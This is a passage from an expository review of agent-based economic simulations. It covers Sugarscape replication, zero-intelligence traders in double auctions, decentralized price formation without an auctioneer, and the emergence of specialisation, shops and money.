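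Epstein and Axtell could reply that someone has to carry the goods and collect the price information, so an account of markets should explain how merchants and price lists arise. Anyone who defends markets by appealing to merchants is also no longer relying on the first welfare theorem, which assumes a common price, and needs a model in which merchants close the gap. Sugarscape shows that willingness to trade and movement are not enough to close it.

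The economist Sidney Winter, whom Peterson interviewed about the book, suspected there may be a limit to how much of human organisation one can understand without making the agents smarter. The market results seem to me to illustrate this limit, or at least to show that the agents need to be able to remember a price.

### How well the findings have held up

The finding that the price settles has held up best. The price also settles in the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's version, in Kremer-Herman and Gupta's, and in Mesa's. *Multi-Level Mesa* (2019) even used the trading economy's base case, from the start of chapter IV, as a standard for checking a library for modelling groups of agents. The agreement between these programs shows that the result isn't a programming accident. But because they all contain some version of rule T, it doesn't show that the price would settle if agents bargained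 differently.

The rise in carrying capacity has been harder to reproduce. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found that trade and lending raised it by only about 3% on average and never by more than 5%, and with a few random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events) it fell slightly. They suggest that the book leaves out details of the set-up, that they may lack the economic expertise the book assumes, or that the computers of the 1990s forced different design decisions. They also let agents hold and trade fractions of a unit, but this doesn't obviously explain the smaller benefit, since it permits small deals that whole units rule out and so should make trade more useful.

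The environment may matter more. Trade can save only agents that would otherwise starve while holding plenty of one food, and their number depends on the vision, metabolism and starting stocks that the modeller chooses. *How Trading Works in the Simulation*, which uses a separate simulation with different trading rules, reports that trade greatly enlarges the population in some environments and mostly helps agents amass wealth in others. It is plausible that trade raises carrying capacity, but I would not rely on any particular percentage.

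Nobody can settle the matter by rerunning the book's original experiments because, as Kremer-Herman and Gupta point out, the book's documentation is too incomplete for readers to recover the starting configuration of any given result. For years it was also hard to find a program that included trade. In 2001 the economist Charlotte Bruun asked a mailing list for an implementation of chapter IV, and Carling (2001) could point only to one by Miles Parker, which covered most of the chapter. Kremer-Herman and Gupta surveyed the available versions and found that the popular one in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, covers only the book's first experimental chapter, and that MASON-Sugarscape, a Java version, covers trade but not disease.

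They call theirs the first complete version since the original, though they seem to have missed other candidates. The Centre's NetLogo program includes trade, loans and disease. CoMSES's *SugarscapeCW (version 1.2.0)*, which is largely code from 2015, reports replicating every function of the original, including the supply and demand curves, with "qualitatively similar" results in most cases.

Even a complete program has to settle points that the book leaves open. When Kehoe translated the rules into formal notation, he found ambiguities and missing information, some of which he could not resolve. A central question is whether agents act in turn or all at once. Epstein and Axtell ran their agents one at a time in random order, and noted that simultaneous movement would need an extra rule for two agents that choose the same site. Kehoe writes that researchers know the two methods give different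 results in general, but not how different the results are in a model as complex as Sugarscape. The order of events clearly matters for trade, as it did for the twins. Kehoe's thesis, *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies* (2015), proposes running a model under several such methods to show that its results don't depend on the choice.

Epstein and Axtell had seen how much a small difference of this kind can matter. With the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Michael Cohen, they adapted Sugarscape to reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, which did not involve trade. The results matched in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, on a grid of 20 by 20, Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 distinct cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The team had kept one difference between the models because it looked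 trivial, but Axtell and colleagues report that it had interesting consequences. Sugarscape activates every agent once per round, while Axelrod's program picks an agent at random each time, so some act twice and others not at all.

The same paper describes Sugarscape's main use as the sufficiency test, which shows that a given set of rules can produce a pattern. Axelrod's model, by contrast, was used to vary each setting systematically. For chapter IV, this means one careful run is enough to show that local trading *can* bring prices close to equilibrium or *can* leave twins unequal. Claims about how large an effect is, or how often it occurs, need many runs over many settings, and these are the claims that later programmers have had trouble reproducing.

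Later research supports the finding that equal agents become unequal, but suggests that trade is only one cause. Stevenson's 2021 model gives identical agents equal opportunities to forage, and large inequalities of wealth still appear. They are largest while the population is still changing, and some of the simulated societies essentially never stabilize. When reproduction uses more of an agent's resources, inequality falls by more than the effect on population growth explains. *Local Sharing and Sociality Effects on Wealth Inequality* (Stevenson, 2023) adds clans that share food, and finds that they can compete with clans that don't only when agents also tend to stay together. In *Origin of Inequality in Transegalitarian Societies* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a simulated society that begins as egalitarian can develop a stable hierarchy. The hierarchy is more meritocratic if members value skill and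 contributions to the community, and more oligarchic if they value accumulated wealth.

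## Can a price form without an auctioneer, and how clever must the traders be?

In Sugarscape, the price of sugar depends on where food grows, which agents starve and who stands next to whom. Other modellers have built hand-coded economies whose agents do little except trade, which makes it easier to see what conditions allow a price to form. Some of these models vary who can meet whom, and others vary how much the traders know or remember.

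### Traders on a circle, a network and a map

In Albin and Foley's *Decentralized, dispersed exchange without an auctioneer* (1992), agents on a circle pay to advertise for partners, then trade at the midpoint of their marginal rates of substitution (MRSs). An example shows how much an agent's position can matter under such a rule. Three agents sit in a row and score a bundle by multiplying apples by bananas. A holds 2 apples and 8 bananas, B holds 5 of each, and C holds 8 apples and 2 bananas. A and C are too far apart to trade with each other.

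A's MRS is 4 bananas per apple and B's is 1, so A buys an apple from B for 2.5 bananas. B is now short of apples and buys one from C for 1.06 bananas. These local trades have in effect moved an apple in the right direction, from C to A, and B has kept 1.44 bananas as the intermediary. All three agents are better off. A's score has risen from 16 to 16.5, B's from 25 to 32.2, and C's from 16 to 21.4. An auctioneer would have called a price of one banana per apple. At that price B would have had no reason to trade, and A and C would each have reached 25.

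Advertising costs are another obstacle. An agent does better to stay silent if reaching a partner costs more than the next trade would bring, so some differences in MRS can persist even between agents who could trade directly.

*Bilateral Trade and 'Small-World' Networks* (Wilhite, 2001) keeps exchange in pairs but varies the network that determines who may trade with whom. The goods are gold and food, and an agent's MRS is again one stock divided by the other, as Tennison explains in *adding trade* (2016).

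Wilhite argues that a few long-distance links reduce how much searching traders must do. If 100 traders can all deal with one another, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If they live in ten separate groups of ten, there are only 450, but each group settles on its own price because no goods pass between groups. Ten more links can join the groups in a ring, but food must then cross five of them to reach the opposite side. Adding five links straight across the ring reduces the longest journey between groups to three links. The traders then have 465 pairs to search, less than a tenth of the original 4,950.

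*Networks, frictions, and price dispersion* supports this mathematically. It proves that when each buyer meets several sellers but not all of them, the shape of the network determines whether different prices can persist. In large random networks, the shapes that rule out price dispersion arise with near certainty, even when any particular buyer and seller are very unlikely to be linked. A single price therefore doesn't require every buyer to be able to meet every seller.

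Some links also cost more to use than others. In *Emergence of Networks in Distance-Constrained Trade*, Venkat and Wakeland (2008) charge traders in proportion to the amount they trade and the distance it travels. When distance is free, the pattern of who trades with whom is random. As the charge rises, a stable pattern appears in which a few hubs have many partners and much of the trade stays in the regions around them. The traders' final welfare falls only modestly, but this depends on where the goods start out. In their earlier *An Agent-Based Model of Trade with Distance-Based Transaction Cost*, Venkat and Wakeland (2006) found that an economy with a geographically lopsided allocation performed poorly, while one with a more even allocation coped well as the charge varied.

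A transport charge can also keep prices apart. If it costs 0.3 bananas to carry an apple between two regions, apples can sell for 1 banana in one and 1.25 in the other, and nobody can gain by moving them. Unlike the gap between Sugarscape's hills, this gap is not a sign that traders have missed a profitable trade. Learning agents in Fruit Market later produced regional prices as well.

### Traders who bid at random

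The agents on circles and networks know exactly what they need and recognise every deal that would help them. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, gave their traders almost none of this ability. They used a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asks. Each market had twelve traders, according to Ladley (2012) in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. A buyer's profit on each unit was its private value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus its private cost.

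In some markets the traders were graduate business students. In others they were programs that drew a price at random between 1 and 200 whenever their turn came. When a bid and an ask crossed, the two parties traded at the earlier of the two prices, and the market cancelled all other standing quotes. The design is interesting partly because it compares two kinds of random trader. Unconstrained traders could quote any price, even one that would lose them money, while constrained traders drew only from prices that would not cause them a loss.

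Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total profit divided by the largest total they could have made. Markets of constrained random traders came close to 99%, about the same as the students' markets, while markets of unconstrained traders did worse. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

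To see how random bids can produce an efficient market, take three buyers who value a good at 180, 140 and 60, and three sellers whose costs are 40, 80 and 150. The most they can gain together is 200, which they reach when the buyers at 180 and 140 buy from the sellers at 40 and 80. The price affects only how buyers and sellers divide that gain.

Without the constraint, the buyer who values the good at 60 might bid 170 and buy from the seller whose cost is 150, which destroys 90 units of value. The constraint prevents this trade. It also tends to direct the goods to the buyers who value them most, although no buyer is trying to outbid anyone. The buyer at 180 bids anywhere from 1 to 180, while the buyer at 60 never bids above 60. If each makes one random bid against one random ask from the cheapest seller, the first buyer's bid succeeds about 35% of the time and the second's about 2%.

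A real budget can have a similar effect. Ladley traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that demand can fall as prices rise even if shoppers behave at random. Suppose shoppers with 12 coins each choose at random among the quantities they can afford. At a price of 2 coins, they buy from zero to six units, three on average. At a price of 3, they buy from zero to four, two on average.

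Traders can all avoid losses and still fall short of full efficiency. In the example, the buyer at 60 could buy from the seller at 40, the buyer at 140 from the seller at 80, and the buyer at 180 from the seller at 150. All six would profit, but their total gain would be 110 instead of 200, because two of them should not have traded. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, found that larger losses of total gain are less likely. A buyer at 130 would often get a good in place of the buyer at 140, which would waste only 10, while a buyer at 60 would seldom do so, which would waste 80.

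According to Ladley's account of the 1997 experiments, several market rules also help. Repeated rounds of quoting give profitable pairs more chances to find each other. Public bids and priority for the best price make it harder for the wrong traders to trade. Collecting all the quotes before matching them raises efficiency further, but the market takes longer to find a price.

### Is it the traders or the rules?

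Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that this is a mistake. A market can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but this prevents losses only if no buyer has more money than the good is worth to them. To ensure that, the organisers would have to find out each buyer's private value and confiscate any extra cash. The problem is clearer when buyers want several units. A buyer who values one unit at 100 and a second at 60 needs 160 to pay for both at those values, and that budget would also allow a losing bid of 150 for the first.

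Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is individual rationality, meaning that a trader takes part only in trades that leave it no worse off. They seem clearly right about this. To avoid losses, a trader must know what the good is worth to it and act on that knowledge, which takes a little intelligence. Since efficiency was lower without the constraint, the traders' behaviour matters.

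Efficiency also depends on the market's rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) kept the constrained traders but changed one rule that Gode and Sunder had described as a simplification. In the original market, each trade cancels all standing quotes, so traders whose quotes were unlucky can draw new ones. In 500 runs with 200 traders, mean efficiency was 91% with this rule. When quotes stayed on the book until the end, each trader could quote only once, mean efficiency was 50%, and every run was less efficient than the worst run under the original rule.

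LiCalzi and colleagues also show that giving only some traders a fresh chance to quote can work about as well as clearing the whole book. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, learning sharply raises efficiency when old quotes stay on the book, but slightly lowers it when each trade clears them. Random traders can do well with so little knowledge because the market lets them try repeatedly.

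Random trading also does badly in some other settings. LiCalzi and colleagues cite work by Paul Brewer and co-authors for environments where people do far better than random programs. An early version of that work is Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*. Traders who could improve their strategy also would not stay random for long. Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to search for better strategies in markets of simple random traders, and found profitable ones (*Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*).

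### Do the random traders agree on a price?

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices in the constrained markets converged towards equilibrium. This claim has held up less well than their claim about efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat reran the model for 150 trading periods and found that prices within a period had a median standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets of human traders.

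The range of prices narrows as a period goes on, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early, and those who remain can agree only on prices near equilibrium. But when the next period begins, everyone returns with fresh values and costs, and prices scatter again because the simulated traders, unlike human ones, don't remember the last period.

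A little learning is enough to fix this. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random traders with simple learners. A learning seller uses past quotes and trades to estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each price, then asks the price with the best expected profit. Learning buyers choose their bids in the same way. With these learners, the median standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as with people.

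*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price among random traders can differ significantly from equilibrium, by an amount that probability theory predicts. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 150. Sellers outnumber buyers, so competition should push the price down to 50. But if a random buyer and a random seller each quote once and their quotes cross, the price averages about 100, because the sellers don't ask for less when they outnumber buyers.

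With more symmetric supply and demand, the equilibrium price lies near the middle of the range, and so does the average of many random prices. Some of the apparent convergence therefore came from the cases Gode and Sunder chose. This objection does not affect their efficiency result. In the example with ten sellers, every trade produces a gain of 100 whatever the price, so the market is fully efficient as long as all five buyers trade, even if they pay twice the equilibrium price.

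Cliff and Bruten responded with a trader that adapts to the market, and LiCalzi and colleagues cite it as evidence that minor improvements on random bidding are enough for convergence. Later researchers have also put language models into double auctions, but those traders are far more sophisticated than the minimum Gode and Sunder were looking for.

### Private prices and imitation

Finding a price in a double auction for one good is simpler than finding prices for a whole economy, where the price of each good affects how much people can spend on the others. Ladley reports that random traders bartering two goods reached efficient allocations close to equilibrium, but that efficiency fell when traders took part in several interlinked markets. Even an auctioneer can fail to find equilibrium prices when there are three goods.

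*The Dynamics of General Equilibrium* (Gintis, 2007) starts from an example the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1960. One agent produces 10 units of X, another 20 of Y and a third 400 of Z. The first wants X and Y in fixed proportions, the second wants Y and Z, and the third wants Z and X. The equilibrium prices are 40, 20 and 1, which make each producer's stock worth 400.

Suppose the auctioneer starts with prices of 43, 18 and 1. X is already too expensive, but its high price has made the X-producer richer, and since Y is cheap, the X-producer wants to consume more of both. By Gintis's formula for demand, the agents together want about 10.26 units of X when only 10 exist. The auctioneer responds to the shortage by raising the price of X, which moves it further from equilibrium. Over thousands of rounds, prices circle the equilibrium in a closed loop and never reach it. Smaller adjustments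 would only slow the cycle. When Gintis added random errors to the prices each agent perceived, the auctioneer's prices drifted ever further from equilibrium.

Gintis then removed the auctioneer and gave each agent its own private prices, which it uses to judge offers. There are 1,000 producers of each good, and their private prices start out random. The simulation works as follows:

1. At the start of each period, every agent receives a fresh stock of the good it produces.
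2. Each agent in turn proposes a swap to a random partner at its own private prices. The partner accepts if, by its own private prices, it would receive more than it gives up. After a trade, agents consume what they can.
3. Every ten periods, the program picks 5% of the agents and compares each with another agent of the same type. The one that has obtained less utility over those ten periods copies the other's private prices.
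4. Each private price then has a 1% chance of moving up or down by a tenth.

An agent that overvalues its own good is repeatedly refused and goes without what it needs, while one that undervalues it trades easily but gets too little in return. Both score poorly and tend to copy agents with better prices, so good prices spread even though no agent knows the total supply or demand. Average prices began up to 40 times too high and converged to equilibrium, and the differences between agents' prices fell almost to zero. *The Emergence of a Price System from Decentralized Bilateral Exchange* (Gintis, 2006), which used an earlier version of the approach, described the resulting prices as "quasi-public", meaning that they remain private but most agents come to hold roughly the same ones.

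To test whether shared prices were to blame for the instability, Gintis (2007) let an auctioneer set prices for a fraction of the agents. When 10% of agents used these public prices, the economy was considerably unstable at first but then settled. When 40% did, prices repeatedly jumped to many times their equilibrium values. Gintis argues that agents who share a price all react to a change in the same way at the same time, whereas errors in private prices partly cancel out. He also cites an experiment in which human traders failed to converge in Scarf's economy when they used a double auction, which works well for a single good.

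The agents still get much help from the program. To copy a more successful agent, an agent has to know how well the other has done and what its private prices are, and real traders usually hide their private prices. Each agent must also accept a good it doesn't consume in order to exchange it later, because the producers of the good it wants have no use for its own product. Gintis coded this willingness into the trading rule.

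His larger economy has ten kinds of goods, 5,000 agents who work and consume, and about 14 firms making each good. Consumers compare three to six firms and buy from the cheapest. Firms cut their prices when they have unsold stock, raise them when they sell out, and copy more profitable firms. The spread of prices averages 5.8% of the mean, and efficiency varies between about 72% and 80%.

This economy still has an auctioneer for capital, since the program sets the rental price in every period at the level where supply equals demand. Gintis acknowledges that the economy is more volatile when firms' demand for capital evolves by imitation instead. The model therefore shows that prices of consumer goods can form by search and imitation, but not that every price can.

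Bilancini and Petri (2008), in *A Comment On Gintis's "The Dynamics of General Equilibrium"*, restrict the result further, to economies without capital goods. When firms use goods such as machines to make other goods, they argue, adjustment by imitation changes the conditions that determine the equilibrium, so the equilibrium shifts as firms approach it. Mandel and Botta (2009), in *A Note on Herbert Gintis' "Emergence of a Price System from Decentralized Bilateral Exchange"*, studied an economy where supply and demand leave the equilibrium completely undetermined. One class of adjustment rules selects the equilibrium with the least trade. In such a case, the price depends as much on how agents learn as on what they need.

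Later mathematical work supported part of the approach. In *Decentralized Pricing and the Equivalence between Nash and Walrasian Equilibrium*, Mandel and Gintis (2016) treat private prices as strategies in a game. The game is in equilibrium when no agent would gain if it alone changed its prices. They give conditions on the rules of trade that link these equilibria to the ones an auctioneer would reach.

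### Why trading in pairs is easier to compute

Axtell makes a different case against the auctioneer, based on how much calculation each method needs. An auctioneer must find one set of prices that balances every market at once. For the general problem, the work required by known methods can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so Axtell calls the auctioneer's version of equilibrium implausible.

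Trading in pairs scales much better. In the 1999 version of the paper, Axtell proves that the number of pairwise interactions needed to reach an efficient allocation is proportional to A × N², where A is the number of agents and N the number of goods. Ten times as many goods therefore require a hundred times as many interactions. Many pairs can also trade at the same time, like processors running in parallel.

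The two methods compute different things, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The auctioneer looks for the particular allocation that everyone would reach by trading at common prices from their original holdings. Trading in pairs finds one of many efficient allocations, and which one depends on who meets whom. Finding any efficient allocation is easier than finding a specific one. The hardness results also concern economies in general, and some economies are simple. When all agents in Sugarscape have the same exponents, one line of arithmetic gives the equilibrium price. Finally, a count of interactions leaves out the search for partners, which Albin and Foley charged for and Wilhite's networks reduced.

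Axtell also notes that the allocations may lie outside the core, in which case some group of agents could have done better by trading their original goods only among themselves.

### Efficiency, a single price and a fair share

The market with buyers at 180, 140 and 60 and sellers at 40, 80 and 150 shows how efficiency, agreement on a price and the division of the gains can come apart. Its equilibrium price can be anywhere from 80 to 140. Here are four ways the trading could go:

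| What happens | Efficiency | Prices | Buyers' total gain | Sellers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best two pairs trade at 110 | 100% | 110, 110 | 100 | 100 |
| The first pair trades at 170, the second at 85 | 100% | 170, 85 | 65 | 135 |
| The first pair trades at 110, the second never meets | 70% | 110 | 70 | 70 |
| Both pairs trade at 139 | 100% | 139, 139 | 42 | 158 |

Random traders in a double auction resemble the second row, since the goods mostly reach the right people but at scattered prices. Gintis's larger economy can show the reverse. When he permanently increased its workforce by half, average prices and their spread were unaffected, but efficiency dropped and had not fully recovered 1,500 periods later. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) concludes from thirty years of such simulations that traders' intelligence matters for some market outcomes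 but hardly affects others.

A market rule may improve one result at the expense of another. When LiCalzi and colleagues cleared the order book after each trade, their random traders became far more efficient. In an experiment by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz that Ladley reviews, random traders' prices were steadier when the book stored more old quotes. The experiments differ in other ways, so they don't prove a trade-off, but a designer who measured only efficiency could miss a loss of price stability.

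LiCalzi and colleagues measure fairness separately, by how close each trader's profit comes to what it would have earned at the equilibrium price. They compared two ways of renewing traders' quotes that could reach similar efficiency. One clears the book with a certain probability after each trade, and the other uses a band of prices around the best quotes. The price band better protected traders' shares. This is a modest notion of fairness, since a trader with little to sell would still earn little. In the fourth row of the table, everyone gets exactly the equilibrium profit for a price of 139.

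Exchange in pairs often fails even this modest test. Agents in the process that Ghosal and Porter study can start with identical holdings and finish with different ones, like Sugarscape's twins. Gintis's traders in the three-good economy can't build up such differences in wealth, because the program replaces their stocks at the start of every period.

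## How do specialised producers, shops and money arise in earlier simulated economies?

Sugarscape's agents harvest the food they need from the land around them, so none takes up an occupation. To study specialisation, modellers needed agents that could make one thing and live by selling it.

In some earlier simulated economies, the modeller fixes both the jobs and the rule for choosing between them, so a run determines only who ends up in which job. In others, agents learn the rule, or the jobs themselves emerge during the run.

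### Farmers and miners

Steiglitz, Honig and Cohen, in *A Computational Market Model Based on Individual Action*, describe an economy of 1,000 agents that each eat one unit of food a day. Every day an agent either farms or mines gold, which it can use to buy food. Its food skill and gold skill are the amounts it can produce in a day. The program draws both at random, and they never change. An agent mines if

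gold skill > yesterday's price × food skill

where the price is in gold per unit of food. In other words, it does whichever job produced the more valuable output at yesterday's price. Dividing an agent's gold skill by its food skill gives the price at which it switches to farming.

Here is a village of five such agents:

| Agent | Food skill | Gold skill | Farms if the price is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
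| A | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |

The village eats five units of food a day. At a food price of 0.4, only A farms, and the village is two units short. At 1.5, A, B and C farm and grow three units more than it needs. At any price from 0.5 up to just below 1, A and B grow exactly five units while the others mine nine units of gold.

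C is a better farmer than B but works as a miner. C would give up one unit of gold for each unit of food it grew, while B gives up only half a unit. B therefore has a comparative advantage in food. The agents do not need to know each other's skills, because each one compares its own two skills with the price.

A daily auction sets the price. Each agent has a target reserve of food and tries to buy or sell the difference between that reserve and its current stock. The further its stock is below the reserve, the higher it bids. With one of the settings that Steiglitz and colleagues illustrate, an agent that has half its reserve and enough gold to buy a full reserve at yesterday's price bids 2.8 times that price.

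This arrangement makes the price overshoot. Buyers bid above yesterday's price and sellers ask below it, so the price rises whenever the agents' total stock is below their total reserves. Suppose the village's price starts at 0.4 and stocks run down. Once the price passes 0.5, B starts farming and the village grows as much food as it eats. But stocks are still low, so the price keeps rising, and C starts farming too once it passes 1. The price starts to fall only when the reserves are full, and by then the village has too many farmers.

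In the full model, prices and trade rose and fell in large cycles, and on some days trade dropped to almost nothing. Agents with high food skill grew rich, but gold skill made no noticeable difference to wealth. Steiglitz and colleagues explain that miners chose their job at one food price and then, on average, had to buy food at a higher one.

Two hundred speculators, who do not farm, mine or eat, entered the market on day 1,000. One kind forecasts the price of food from a weighted average of past prices, buys when food is cheap compared with the forecast and sells when it is expensive. The other kind trades on changes in the price's slope. After they entered, the price generally stayed within 5–10% of equilibrium and total wealth grew faster. Skill at mining gold now also brought wealth, since good miners could count on buying food at a reasonable price. The speculators kept only a small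 part of the extra wealth.

Speculators act like merchants, which Sugarscape lacks, but they move food between days rather than between hills. The modellers programmed this role, whereas some of Fruit Market's agents later learned to be merchants. The speculators' success also limited their profits. Those that follow the slope needed large price swings, so they did very well alone, but most lost their money when the forecasters were also present.

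This model fixes the jobs and the choice rule, leaving open only which agents do which job. That depends partly on skill differences the program created, as the split between builders and gatherers later did in the AI Economist. If all 1,000 agents had the same two skills, they would all switch jobs at the same price, and the whole population would farm one day and mine another. The more interesting finding is that agents could not fully benefit from specialising until prices were stable.

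The central auction seems to matter less. Steiglitz and colleagues got similar results when they matched the highest bidder with the cheapest seller, then the next pair, and so on, with each pair trading at the midpoint of its two offers.

### Roles that agents recognise by signs

In Deborah Duong's simulation, each agent can grow several crops, such as oats, peas, beans and barley, and needs a mixture to eat. No agent starts with a job, so each has to learn what to grow and whom to trade with. This is difficult because specialising in oats makes sense only if another agent grows peas and wants oats.

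Duong's solution is to give the agents signs to wear. In Duong and Grefenstette's (2005) version, *SISTER*, two agents trade if their plans correspond and they are wearing the right signs. Each agent simultaneously learns which sign to look for in a partner and which to display. They call this double induction.

Suppose a few oat-growers happen to display a star. Agents that need oats do well by looking for stars, so other oat-growers gain by displaying one. Agents then expect oats from any newcomer with a star, so the newcomer does best by growing them. The star has come to mean "oat-grower", though in another run it might have meant "pea-grower". The role can outlive every agent that holds it, because the knowledge is in agents' expectations of each other. In *SISTER* this shared knowledge includes how to divide the work of making composite goods.

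Signs that start out meaningless can acquire other social meanings. Tesfatsion mentions one model in which they came to mark classes, and another in which agents learned to use them truthfully or deceptively. Lying would achieve little in Duong's model, because a pea-grower with a star would attract partners whose plans did not match its own.

Each of Duong's agents usually settled on growing one crop and trading it for the others. In some runs, one crop also became a standard medium of exchange. Signs may help a crop become money, because an agent that accepts barley only to trade it again has to know who will take it.

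The modeller doesn't fix the jobs or how agents choose them here, so this is stronger evidence of emergent specialisation than the farmers and miners provide. The modeller still supplies the list of crops, the set of signs and the mechanism that carries out a trade once two plans match.

### Shops that open and fail

Most people buy from shops rather than from other households. *The Emergence of Economic Organization* (Howitt and Clower, 2000) starts with an economy without shops and lets agents open them.

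The model has ten goods and 2,160 agents. Each agent receives one unit of a single good every week and wants to consume one other good, with 24 agents for each combination of good received and good wanted. Goods spoil at the end of the week. Agents can trade only through shops, each shop deals in only two goods, and an agent can be a regular customer of at most two shops. An agent can therefore swap the good it receives for the good it wants at one shop, or swap it for a third good and trade that for the good it wants at a second shop.

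Every week the program goes through five steps:

1. One randomly chosen agent has an idea for a shop that trades the good it receives for the good it wants. It asks four potential customers, two on each side of the market, and opens if at least one on each side would switch to it.
2. Agents look for better shops. Those that cannot yet trade profitably always search, while the rest search with a probability of 5%. A searcher checks one random location and asks two similar agents where they shop.
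3. Customers trade at the posted prices.
4. Any shop that fails to cover its costs in both goods has a 1% chance of closing.
5. Shops adjust their forecasts towards the week's actual sales and set new prices.

A shop's prices have to cover a fixed weekly cost and a normal return for the owner. Suppose a shop expects customers to bring in 100 apples and 80 pieces of gold, and needs to keep 15 of each. It can pay 65 pieces of gold for the 100 apples, or 0.65 each. If only 50 pieces of gold come in, it can pay just 0.35 per apple, and its apple-sellers will start looking for other shops. A shop that loses customers who bring one good therefore tends to lose those who bring the other.

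Fixed costs also explain why one good tends to become money. With direct barter, the economy would need 45 shops, one for each pair of goods, and each would have 48 customers. If every shop trades some good for gold, nine shops are enough and each can have 432 customers. Provided other shops also deal in gold, a new shop that trades apples for gold can serve anyone who has apples or wants them, a much larger market than it would have trading apples for oranges. Once a good is slightly more common in shops than the others, new shops that deal in it are more likely to survive, which makes it more common still.

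Howitt and Clower ran this economy 6,000 times, for up to 400 simulated years each. In just over 90% of runs, at least 99% of agents came to trade profitably or own a shop, and stayed that way for ten years. More than 99% of these developed economies also came to use a single good as money when shops had overhead costs, compared with fewer than 3% when they had none. The change was usually sudden, sometimes after decades of nearly constant trading patterns.

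Higher shop overheads often helped a full market develop. The overhead was zero for the first good and rose by the same amount for each good after it. A full market developed in 81% of runs when this step was 2 units a week, and in all 2,000 runs with steps of 14 to 20. Shops with low overheads could survive with few customers, which left the economy stuck with several competing currencies and some agents unable to trade. At a step of 22, however, only 26% of runs succeeded. A shop dealing in the tenth good then had to keep 203 of the 216 units the whole economy produced each week.

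The good that was cheapest to trade became money in 83% of the cases where money emerged, and the second cheapest in 14%. When Howitt and Clower made the second good more plentiful and more widely wanted, its share rose to 60%. They also merged pairs of economies, one using the cheapest good as money and the other using the second cheapest. Among mergers that ended with a single money, the cheaper good won in 96% with a step of 2 and in 99.6% with a step of 4.

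Howitt and Clower fixed what each agent produces, how it shops and how shopkeepers set prices. A run determines who keeps a shop, which shops survive and which good, if any, becomes money. The restrictions on shops and customers explain much of the result. Since an agent can use only two shops, nine shops can connect all ten goods only if every shop trades one common good. In a few settings a complete set of barter shops could also have covered its costs, but no run ended with one. The simulation therefore adds to the cost argument by showing that shopkeepers with no overall plan reached the monetary arrangement rather than the barter one. The details are in the released source code, *HowClow.cpp* (1998).

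### Learning to accept money

Howitt and Clower's customers use money because the shops give them no alternative. But an agent that trades face to face has to decide whether to accept something it doesn't want. *Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) tested whether agents could learn to make this decision.

The simulation used a model that the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright published in 1989. It has three types of agent. Type 1 consumes good 1 and produces good 2, type 2 consumes good 2 and produces good 3, and type 3 consumes good 3 and produces good 1. No two types want each other's products, so some agents have to accept a good they don't consume and trade it later. Each agent can store one unit at a time, and storage costs are lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3. Every period, the program pairs the agents at random.

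In Kiyotaki and Wright's fundamental equilibrium, good 1 serves as money. A type 2 agent swaps its good 3 for good 1 with a type 3 agent, then swaps good 1 for good 2 with a type 1 agent. In the speculative equilibrium, type 1 agents also accept good 3, although it costs more to store than the good they give up, because they can trade it to type 3 agents for good 1.

Whether this speculation is worthwhile depends on how much agents value consumption. When everyone else follows the fundamental pattern, a type 1 agent has a 1/6 chance per period of obtaining good 1 if it holds good 2, and a 1/3 chance if it holds good 3. In the first experiment, consumption was worth 100 points, so the expected gain from holding good 3 was about 17 points a period, less than the extra storage cost of 19. When consumption was worth 500 points, the expected gain was about 83 points, which made speculation worthwhile.

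Marimon and colleagues' agents learn with a classifier system, an early form of reinforcement learning. The system is a list of rules, such as "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade", each with a score called its strength. The strongest rule that fits the situation decides what the agent does. A rule gains strength when it leads to good results and passes part of that strength back to the rule that acted before it, so a trading rule can gain strength from consumption that comes later. All 50 agents of a type share one rule list, so they learn from each other's experience.

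In the first experiment, the agents learned the fundamental equilibrium. After 1,000 periods, type 2 agents held good 1 about 51% of the time, compared with 50% in theory. In the second experiment, patient agents should have speculated, bearing a cost now for a better trade later. Type 1 agents should have held good 3 about 29% of the time, but they never did. They had learned to accept it, but their rules for eating were too general to distinguish between goods, so they ate it at once for no benefit instead of carrying it to a type 3 agent. Marimon and colleagues suggest that these agents also experimented too little and were short-sighted early on, because a rule with a delayed reward takes time to gain strength.

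A third economy had both a speculative and a fundamental equilibrium. It looked speculative after 500 periods but had nearly reached the fundamental equilibrium by period 1,000. Marimon and colleagues conclude that short-sightedness was not the cause here.

The agents also learned to trade with a token that had no other use. The program gave 48 of these tokens to randomly chosen agents and prevented anyone from consuming them. The tokens cost nothing to store, and agents soon accepted them from one another.

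This model fixes what each type of agent produces, so a division of labour cannot emerge. It leaves the rules for trading and eating open, but the agents do not have to look for partners or invent swapping.

### People in a virtual village

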